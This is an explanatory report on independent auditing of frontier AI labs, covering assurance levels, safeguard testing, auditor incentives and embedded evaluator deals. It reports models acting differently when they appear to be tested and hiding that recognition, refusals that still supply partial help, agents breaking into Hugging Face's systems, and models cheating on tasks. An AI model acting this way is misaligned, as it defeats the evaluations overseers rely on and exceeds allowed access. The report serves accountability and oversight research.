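Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all labs near the frontier, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they regarded level 1 as the highest anyone had reached. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first examples.

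The paper describes the levels as preliminary sketches and its cost estimates as highly uncertain. Its account of what an auditor could detect at each level also rests on expert judgment, since nobody has yet tried the upper levels on a leading lab. Several of its authors work for organizations that test models or would supply audits, so they have an interest in demand for audits. That is a reason to try the levels before relying on them, though the argument about abstraction errors is sound regardless of who makes it.

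### Getting to the higher levels

An auditor can check every document a lab provides and still miss one the lab withheld. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, and their main technical answer is to account for the lab's computing power. Suppose a lab's chips could have done 100 units of work in three months, and the auditor can match 92 of them to logged work (invented figures). Any secret training run then used at most 8 units. The auditor can rule out the secret training of a dangerous model that takes 50 units in that period, but not one that takes 5. The paper also suggests rewarding employees who report hidden models, which would cost far less than new hardware.

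A second obstacle is that auditors need to see what a lab most wants to protect. Labs could vet auditors and divide the secrets among them. They could also use zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic proofs that let a lab prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data. These are still too slow for routine use on the largest models. Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute have tried a related kind of protected testing, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

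Auditors would also have to keep monitoring the lab after the first inspection. They could work inside it with an employee's access, as some bank examiners do. Or the lab could install a data diode, which sends a small, agreed set of readings out of a data center and physically cannot carry commands back in. The paper estimates that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if large investments began soon. It calls for pilots at the leading labs in the meantime.

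### A worked example

Suppose a lab writes that its "safeguards block misuse for biological weapons". An auditor can't check that claim as written because it omits which products it covers, whether the attacker is an untrained teenager or a virologist with a month to spare, and how often the safeguards may fail. The auditor first asks the lab to narrow the claim, perhaps to "On our website and programming interface, our safeguards stop at least 99% of requests for practical help with making the pathogens on our list."

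The table applies levels 1 and 3 to this invented claim.

| Step | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The launch version with its filters on and off; a version trained not to refuse; the lab's test report; a summary of the safeguards | All of that, plus the weights, every past filter setting, a list of customers with exemptions, incident reports, records of banned accounts and staff messages about the launch |
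| Test | Three weeks of attempts by biologists and people skilled at defeating safeguards | Months of attempts, some from ordinary accounts that the lab can't recognize as the auditor's; harmful tasks split between accounts; attempts to steal the weights |
| Sample | Some of the lab's own test conversations, graded again | Real conversations, both random and from suspicious accounts; release decisions; interviews with the staff who set the filters |
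| Sign | "In three weeks we found no reliable way past the safeguards on this version. We did not examine other products or the security of the weights." | "The safeguards ran on every product covered by the claim and met the 99% figure throughout the year. This conclusion lapses if the lab changes the filters." |

An auditor tests a model without its safeguards to find out whether it can do anything they need to block. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio asked OpenAI's model to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening at DNA-synthesis companies. The version intended for launch refused. A version without safeguards usually found a known method that defeats one commercial screening program, although a criminal would find it inconvenient to use. The reliability of the safeguards therefore matters, because they were what stopped the launch version.

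After OpenAI released the model to a limited set of trusted organizations, SecureBio tested its safeguards with harmless and high-risk biology prompts. The model answered 99% of the harmless prompts properly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. Such a result would count against the invented claim above. The lab might reply that it classifies prompts differently from SecureBio, which chose them, and an auditor would have to settle that before declaring the claim false. The result also doesn't mean that a third of attempts to build a weapon would succeed, since producing a working pathogen takes much more than one answer.

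Counting refusals can also mislead. When SecureBio tested the earlier GPT-5.5, the model's responses sometimes contained a refusal followed by an "alternative" that solved part of the original problem. On one planning task, every run included a refusal, but the answers still earned points. An auditor who used software to count refusals would have recorded a perfect result on that task, so somebody has to read what follows each refusal.

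Sampling has limits that a little arithmetic makes clear. If a share *p* of the conversations that a filter lets through are harmful, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is the true share of harmful conversations and *n* is the number sampled at random, setting the chance of finding none to 5% gives *p* of about 3/*n*. An auditor who samples 3,000 conversations this way and finds nothing harmful can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below 1 in 1,000. If the filter lets through 10 million conversations, up to 10,000 of them could still be harmful, so the level 3 auditor also samples suspicious accounts, where failures are more likely.

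### How access limits the conclusion

An auditor who can use only the public interface sees what customers see, which makes the interface the right place to test whether the filters are running. But if an attack fails, the auditor can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability, a safeguard caught the request, or the attack was clumsy. The auditor also can't test models that the lab uses only internally.

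Testing a model without its safeguards can show what the model is able to do, but not how well the safeguards work. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from April 2 to 9, 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The model refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 had, but SecureBio had tested GPT-5.4 with its filters on. SecureBio therefore declined to draw a conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse such prompts in real use. It also said it had not systematically tried to break the safeguards. A lab that cited this work as proof of effective safeguards would be claiming more than SecureBio concluded.

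An auditor at level 2 can look for results that the lab left out by comparing the system card with the lab's internal test logs. Brundage and colleagues expect this to expose a lab that has selectively reported favorable results. This check addresses the suspicion that the report is marketing more directly than anything else an audit could add.

Records are hard to interpret without the people who made them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* An engineer can explain why a test stopped halfway, or mention a model version missing from the reports. Staff can also misremember or protect their colleagues, so an auditor would still compare what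 they say with the logs.

Short testing periods also limit what an audit can conclude. SecureBio belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group whose AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside testing. Under that standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to five for GPT-6 Astra, and that SecureBio cut the scope of its work and ended up with four. That is well short of the few weeks that even level 1 assumes. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio's published rules require it to report when its access was inadequate, so readers at least know what it could not examine.

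### Where testing itself runs out

More access would not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results reveal much "outside of the specific settings" of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said this gets harder as evaluators move from a single model to a system and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

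Judging by their comments, neither thinks evaluation is pointless. As an example of what it has achieved, Mallen said there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on tasks, they are not doing so in pursuit of some long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, said evaluations are among the best evidence the industry has about safety, but acknowledged that nobody can easily say when they are sufficient. An auditor of the invented bioweapons claim can therefore report how the safeguards performed against the attacks tried, but has to argue separately that real attackers would do no better.

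After an audit, a lab can keep the same model but change its instructions, its tools or the sensitivity of its filters, and any of these changes can affect how safe the product is. Brundage and colleagues say that some providers switch to a weaker version when their servers are busy, without telling the evaluators who are testing it. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which a conclusion holds, and withdraw or downgrade it when those conditions change. Things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, might need a review every year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another, and software would monitor the product's behavior continuously. But the field hasn't agreed how large a change should cancel an audit. The threshold has to be high enough that labs don't need a new audit every week, but low enough that a certificate doesn't stay valid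 after the product has changed substantially.

The hardest problem may be that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported in August 2026 that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. When its researchers kept the tasks the same and varied only the user's identity, the effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work at AI labs. Older models sometimes mentioned recognizing the person in their written reasoning, but newer ones don't, which makes the behavior harder to detect. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko.

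Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, went further in a public statement quoted by NPR, writing that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behavior when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt was less convinced of the value of reading random real conversations, because that finds problems only after they have happened. Both points seem right, and a high-level audit would probably need real conversations as well as tests designed to look like them.

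A model may behave better when it is being audited, which affects some safety claims much more than others. A separate filter that scores each request for dangerous biology is unlikely to work differently during an audit. Claims that a model is honest, or has no aims of its own, are more affected because they depend on the model's own behavior.

### When the audit becomes the advertisement

A lab that has paid for an audit will want to mention it. The phrase "independently audited" is reassuring, but it can be true of a three-week check on one version of one model. In financial auditing, the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI audits could produce the same "expectations gap".

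A lab can benefit from an audit without distorting the findings, by inviting auditors to examine its best-behaved product or by quoting only the better half of a result. A company with GPT-5.6 Sol's scores could truthfully advertise that outside testers found its model answered 99% of safe biology questions, and leave out the 66% score. Where it can, SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the lab's to keep its findings from being taken out of context.

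Labs can also advertise outside testing without acting on what the testers found. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate fix in response. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly or without crediting the evaluator, so the share they ignored could be much lower. But a customer who reads that outsiders tested a model cannot tell which findings led to a change.

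The best protection against a lab reducing an audit to the slogan "independently audited" is for the auditor to state the scope and assurance level next to the conclusion. Under the paper's proposal, the auditor lists what the audit left out and why, including anything the lab refused to show. The lab may publish a shorter version to protect secrets, but the auditor has to attest that it is a fair summary. For the invented bioweapons claim, a level 1 summary might read: "This audit provides limited assurance. We tested one model through its programming interface for three weeks. We did not examine other products or the security of the weights."

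Stating an audit's level of assurance won't always prevent misunderstanding. Few customers know what "limited assurance" means, and journalists may drop the phrase, as they drop other caveats. Labs could also advertise a level 2 audit of a minor product as if it covered the whole company. A careful reader can catch this by checking the stated scope, but the auditor would have to be willing to object in public.

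The companies in the White House agreement have a deadline for hiring auditors but, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A lab could therefore announce in January that it has an independent safety auditor, long before that auditor has reached any conclusion.

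## Who appoints, pays and can censor the auditor

An outside audit should make it riskier for a lab to exaggerate, but an auditor who reports something embarrassing may lose the client. Other companies that want an easy audit will also avoid that auditor and hire one known for leniency.

The auditor's choice resembles the lab's own choice about whether to overstate a claim. Let B be the business that an honest bad report would cost the auditor, q the chance that someone catches a softened report, and D what the auditor would then lose. An auditor who cares only about money will soften the report when

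B > q × D

A rich client makes B large. Few people see the auditor's evidence, so q is usually small. The inequality can't show how often auditors give in, but four economists measured that among factory auditors in India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a fast-growing industrial state, ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to have an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the state regulator. The court's safeguards were that the regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

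The system still worked badly. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At those prices, some auditors presumably skipped some measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and gave them only a cursory review.

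Together with the regulator, the researchers tried out a different system for two years. They took 473 plants, put 233 of them into the new system at random and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
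- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

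| Readings within the legal limit | According to auditors | According to repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | About 85% | About 56% |
| New system | About 67% | About 62% |

Auditors in the old system therefore falsely passed about 29% of all readings, roughly two-thirds of those that should have failed. The new system cut the share of false passes by about 80%.

The readings for airborne particles show how auditors cheated. In the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while repeat checks found 59% over it. Auditors placed 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean, but the repeat checks found only 19% there. In the new system, auditors still placed 39% of plants in this range, compared with 14% in the repeat checks, so some cheating continued.

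In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and still found higher pollution readings under the new terms, which suggests that the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and they also had the most to fear, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten.

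Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say which mattered most. They argue that the parts depended on each other. A plant can bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody repeats the readings. Repeat checks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because lenient auditors still win the contracts. Random assignment also fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. In terms of the inequality, random assignment and flat pay shrank B, the repeat checks raised q, and the better fee raised D.

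The Gujarat experiment applies only partly to AI labs. In Gujarat, each pollutant had a legal limit, and a second team could repeat a reading within days. Few AI safety claims come with a number and a legal limit, and anyone repeating an AI audit would need access to the same secrets. An AI auditor could also please a lab without inventing a figure, by narrowing the scope or softening the summary, and a repeat measurement would not reveal either. Still, the experiment is unusually strong evidence that the terms of the job affect what auditors report, because the plants were assigned to different terms at random.

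### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade debts by how likely the borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the company selling the debt usually paid for the grade, and the agencies gave top grades to many bundles of mortgages that later collapsed.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of rating agencies' incentives. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of loans that banks sell in slices. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared the grades that the same companies received from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The grades differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

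Neither study used random assignment, so both are weaker evidence than the experiment in Gujarat. But they concern large, sophisticated firms, whose valuable reputations evidently didn't remove the problem. AI auditors are more like these firms than like a small company that sells factory inspections for a few hundred dollars.

### The terms inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-level access. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six people from METR had started work there. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

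OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire is analyzing models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

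The third arrangement is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed on September 29, promising to hire auditors. President Trump has called it "morally binding", but it contains no rules on how the reviews should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Under deadlines the White House set later, the companies must also form internal safety teams by December 31, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

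| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual Transluce staff | Each company |
| Who pays | METR's donors and public funders | METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and equipment | No rule |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Agreed models, data and documents; conversations mainly with approved employees | No rule |
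| Who may redact or delay | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but has no veto; METR can object in public | OpenAI can redact nonpublic information and ask for a delay; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | No rule |
| After a bad finding | METR can publish it | Transluce gives its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | No rule |

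METR's position at Anthropic is by far the strongest of these. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that the regulator, not the bank, sends the examiners.

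METR's terms don't extend to everyone who evaluates Anthropic's models. The company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier for its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge. METR is in the top tier. Evaluators described as "independent" may therefore differ greatly in how freely they can speak.

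OpenAI's assessors have less access than Altman promised in September. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It has six weeks, starting in early December, and can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they may speak only with authorized employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive.

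Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects most to the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. Employees help outsiders find their blind spots, she told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

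In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners for valuable investigations, but that the program falls well short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI says the program supports its commitments under the White House accord. If so, a company can meet those commitments with terms it wrote itself.

Transluce does have a useful way to contest OpenAI's decisions about access or redactions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted findings even if the public doesn't. But Transluce's published terms don't oblige OpenAI to fix a problem or hold back a model, and Reuters' account of METR's terms at Anthropic mentions no such duty either.

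### Conflicts of interest, with and without a fee

Anthropic's deal with the consulting firm Accenture comes closest to the old system in Gujarat. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture has a separate arrangement to encourage businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI. NPR found that neither company's press release acknowledged the possible conflict of interest, and Anthropic didn't respond to its request for comment.

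An unfavorable report could therefore lose Accenture an evaluation contract, and it might also make Anthropic's products harder to sell to Accenture's own clients. Accenture may still do honest work, and it knows how large companies use AI, which Anthropic gives as a reason for choosing it. But readers will find it hard to tell an honest favorable report from a lenient one, especially as Anthropic has reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators that are new to it.

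METR doesn't take money from AI companies. Individual donors, philanthropic organizations and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute support it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But METR has disclosed that it works with unreleased models and uses AI companies' products without paying for all the computing power. It wrote that both give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". In the inequality, B then stands for future access instead of future fees. For an organization that studies the most advanced models, losing access could be as bad as losing a client.

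METR's work on the Hugging Face attack shows how depending on a developer for access can affect a report. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. They had planned two days there but needed six, spread over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only at the last visit, after the investigators had pointed out gaps. The investigators later changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they stood by their findings and that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of nonpublic information, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

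That unusually frank admission is a reason to trust METR and Redwood more than an evaluator who claims to feel no pressure. It also means that removing the fee doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. The two organizations' concern was reasonable, because a harsher tone might have informed the public better but prevented the next investigation.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants laws to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

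### Why labs want to choose and redact

The labs have some good reasons for wanting control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Labs can be accountable without giving the evidence to everyone if they give it to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

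Labs also worry that an evaluator who has seen one lab's methods could carry them to another, since METR works with OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as Anthropic. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from the METR team for this reason, though it says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Reuters reported that the labs had discussed further measures, such as having an employee watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

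An employee in the room might stop a leak, but would also make it harder for staff to speak freely. Barring evaluators from working at two labs would protect secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on one client.

Skilled evaluators are scarce, which gives labs another argument for choosing their own. Anthropic wants people who understand, for example, how a model might fake good behavior during a test. METR appears in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs, whereas the researchers in Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. With so few AI evaluators, a random draw might give a lab an auditor who lacks the skills for the job. Labs may be partly responsible for the shortage, because evaluators can't gain experience with evidence that labs won't show them.

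None of this justifies a lab controlling the conclusions, and the labs say publicly that they don't want to. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Ten days later, Anthropic announced much freer terms for METR. Anthropic said the sources' description didn't fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. If the two sources are right, the terms improved under negotiation and public attention, so they could get worse again when the attention fades.

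Redactions are hard to judge because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

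Anthropic's public sentence was probably true, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that the speed-up was well below two. METR, an outsider with access to the private version, corrected that impression, and Anthropic didn't stop it. Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without most of the evidence, so it has to trust METR much as it once had to trust Anthropic. That is still an improvement, because METR doesn't sell the model.

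Evaluators can reduce the damage from redactions by explaining how they affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. Transluce has the right to disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says an essential part of the deal is OpenAI's agreement that Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work.

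OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because the data are unfavorable, but it may withhold them for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. One of those reasons could easily apply to an unfavorable result, and an outsider would struggle to prove that OpenAI had used it as a pretext.

The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because those models may be a lab's most dangerous. Some details of an unreleased product are legitimate secrets, but OpenAI could redact them, as it does for released models.

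### Changing who appoints and who pays

Anthropic pays Accenture, but acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators. Stanciuc reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding, neither of which exists yet.

A pool would not have to be large. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a high-assurance audit costs several million dollars a year. Auditing all six companies in the White House accord at $5 million each would cost $30 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, or about $200 million a year. The labs could afford the audits even if each one cost several times the estimate.

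Pooling the money helps less if each lab can still pick its auditor from a list, since an auditor would still gain from being known as easy to work with. The auditor has to be chosen by a regulator or at random instead. Labs could keep the right to object to a particular auditor on security grounds, which would ease much of their worry about leaks without letting them select a friendly one. But with few qualified auditors, a lab with unlimited objections would in effect be choosing its own.

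Elon Musk has proposed that labs test each other's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Rivals have plenty of skilled staff and little wish to flatter each other. But they also have a reason to exaggerate a competitor's faults and to learn its secrets, and labs that expect to be tested in return might quietly agree to test each other leniently.

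Licensing would let a public body set minimum skills and remove auditors who cheat. The United States took a similar step after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit board that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

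Licenses alone did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat. Many falsified their reports while the plants chose and paid them, even though they could lose their certificates. The risk of losing a license deters an auditor only if somebody checks the work. For AI, a second team could repeat a sample of each auditor's tests and reread some of the logs. None of the three arrangements in the table is known to include such a check.

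The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require leading labs to embed outside evaluators in their development process. This requirement would improve the evaluators' bargaining position, because a lab could no longer do without them. It would do much less for their independence if each lab could still replace one evaluator with another.

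Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web reported that evaluators would need no license under the draft, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Without licenses, new evaluators could start work sooner, which matters while there are so few, but an evaluator that covered up a problem would have no license to lose.

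Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behavior. Among other things, she wants a duty to fix the faults testers find and a clear division of responsibilities, so that evaluation doesn't become a "checkbox exercise". The experience in Gujarat supports her, because plants there cleaned up when honest reports reached a regulator that could cut off their electricity. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so a lab could still release a model even if an auditor had proved the lab's safety claim false.

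## Common standards for reporting safety tests

Even an auditor with full access and no fear of losing the client needs a standard to check a lab against. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) argues that the labs already have their own safety procedures but lack a written standard they must meet and auditors to verify that they have met it.

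For now, each lab decides what to report about each test. It can give the model's score but leave out the experts' score, or describe the questions but not how many attempts the model had. A fixed reporting format limits that choice and makes gaps easier to see. If every card had a line for the experts' score, readers would notice when a lab left it blank. They could also compare two labs' results directly.

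### What STREAM requires

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a detailed format of this kind for dangerous-capability evaluations, after consulting 23 experts, some of them at leading labs. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups and covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons.

| Group (number of criteria) | What the lab must report |
|---|---|
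| Threat relevance (3) | The danger the test concerns; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading (9) | The number and format of the questions; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation (3) | The exact version of the model; the safeguards switched on; the prompts, tools and computing limits |
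| Performance (3) | Average or best scores; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline (5) | How human experts did, who they were and how long they had; or why there is no human score, and what to compare with instead |
| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have changed it; a forecast for the next few months; how long staff had to consider the results before launch; any disagreements |

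No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, a lab describes its graders if people graded the answers, or its grading software if software did. Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth one point. A lab gets half a point for giving a confidence interval with its score, and the full point if it also states how many times it ran the test. All of this has to be in the lab's own report, so a lab earns nothing for human scores that appear only in another paper.

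A lab may withhold a sensitive detail without losing points if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and that body vouches for it in the report. This gives labs that cite secrecy a practical way to have, for example, the grading scheme for a bioweapons test reviewed by someone outside the lab without making it public.

STREAM measures only how well a lab describes a test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report could comply fully even if its tests were badly flawed, and they warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. The standard also applies to the tests a lab chooses to report. If a lab ran ten biology benchmarks and published the six most reassuring, it could describe all six perfectly. The lab is supposed to mention other important evidence, but it decides what counts as important.

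### Three labs' reports compared

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (October 2025) applied the STREAM standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of their time. The labs had published all three before STREAM existed, so the study measured what labs did without a standard. For most of the tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately. All three researchers then settled any disagreements and sent the results to the labs for comment.

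At least one lab met 16 of the 23 relevant criteria fully or partly, and at least one met eight fully. Individual tests did much worse.

| | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria at least partly met | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | At most 11 of 23 on any test | At most 5 of 19 on any test |
| Experts' score on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labeled confidence intervals on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
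| Sample question from any test | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. All three labs used a version of SecureBio's virology test, and each left out something that another included. The missing fact was often in the benchmark's original paper, and the lab could have added it in a sentence.

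The omissions affected how dangerous the models looked. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test.

OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The equal scores suggest that o3 was no more capable than o1, but the easier version may have reached its ceiling. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it. OpenAI could still have told readers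 how the format might affect the result, as it did for another test it had modified.

Three reports are a small sample, and the three researchers had helped write the standard they applied. They had the impression that labs' reports were becoming more detailed, so current ones may do better.

A more serious limit is that STREAM's first version doesn't cover trials with human participants, although McCaslin and colleagues offer some preliminary guidance on them. Anthropic could therefore have earned a perfect STREAM score without explaining how it graded its planning trial, which was its most direct evidence about novices.

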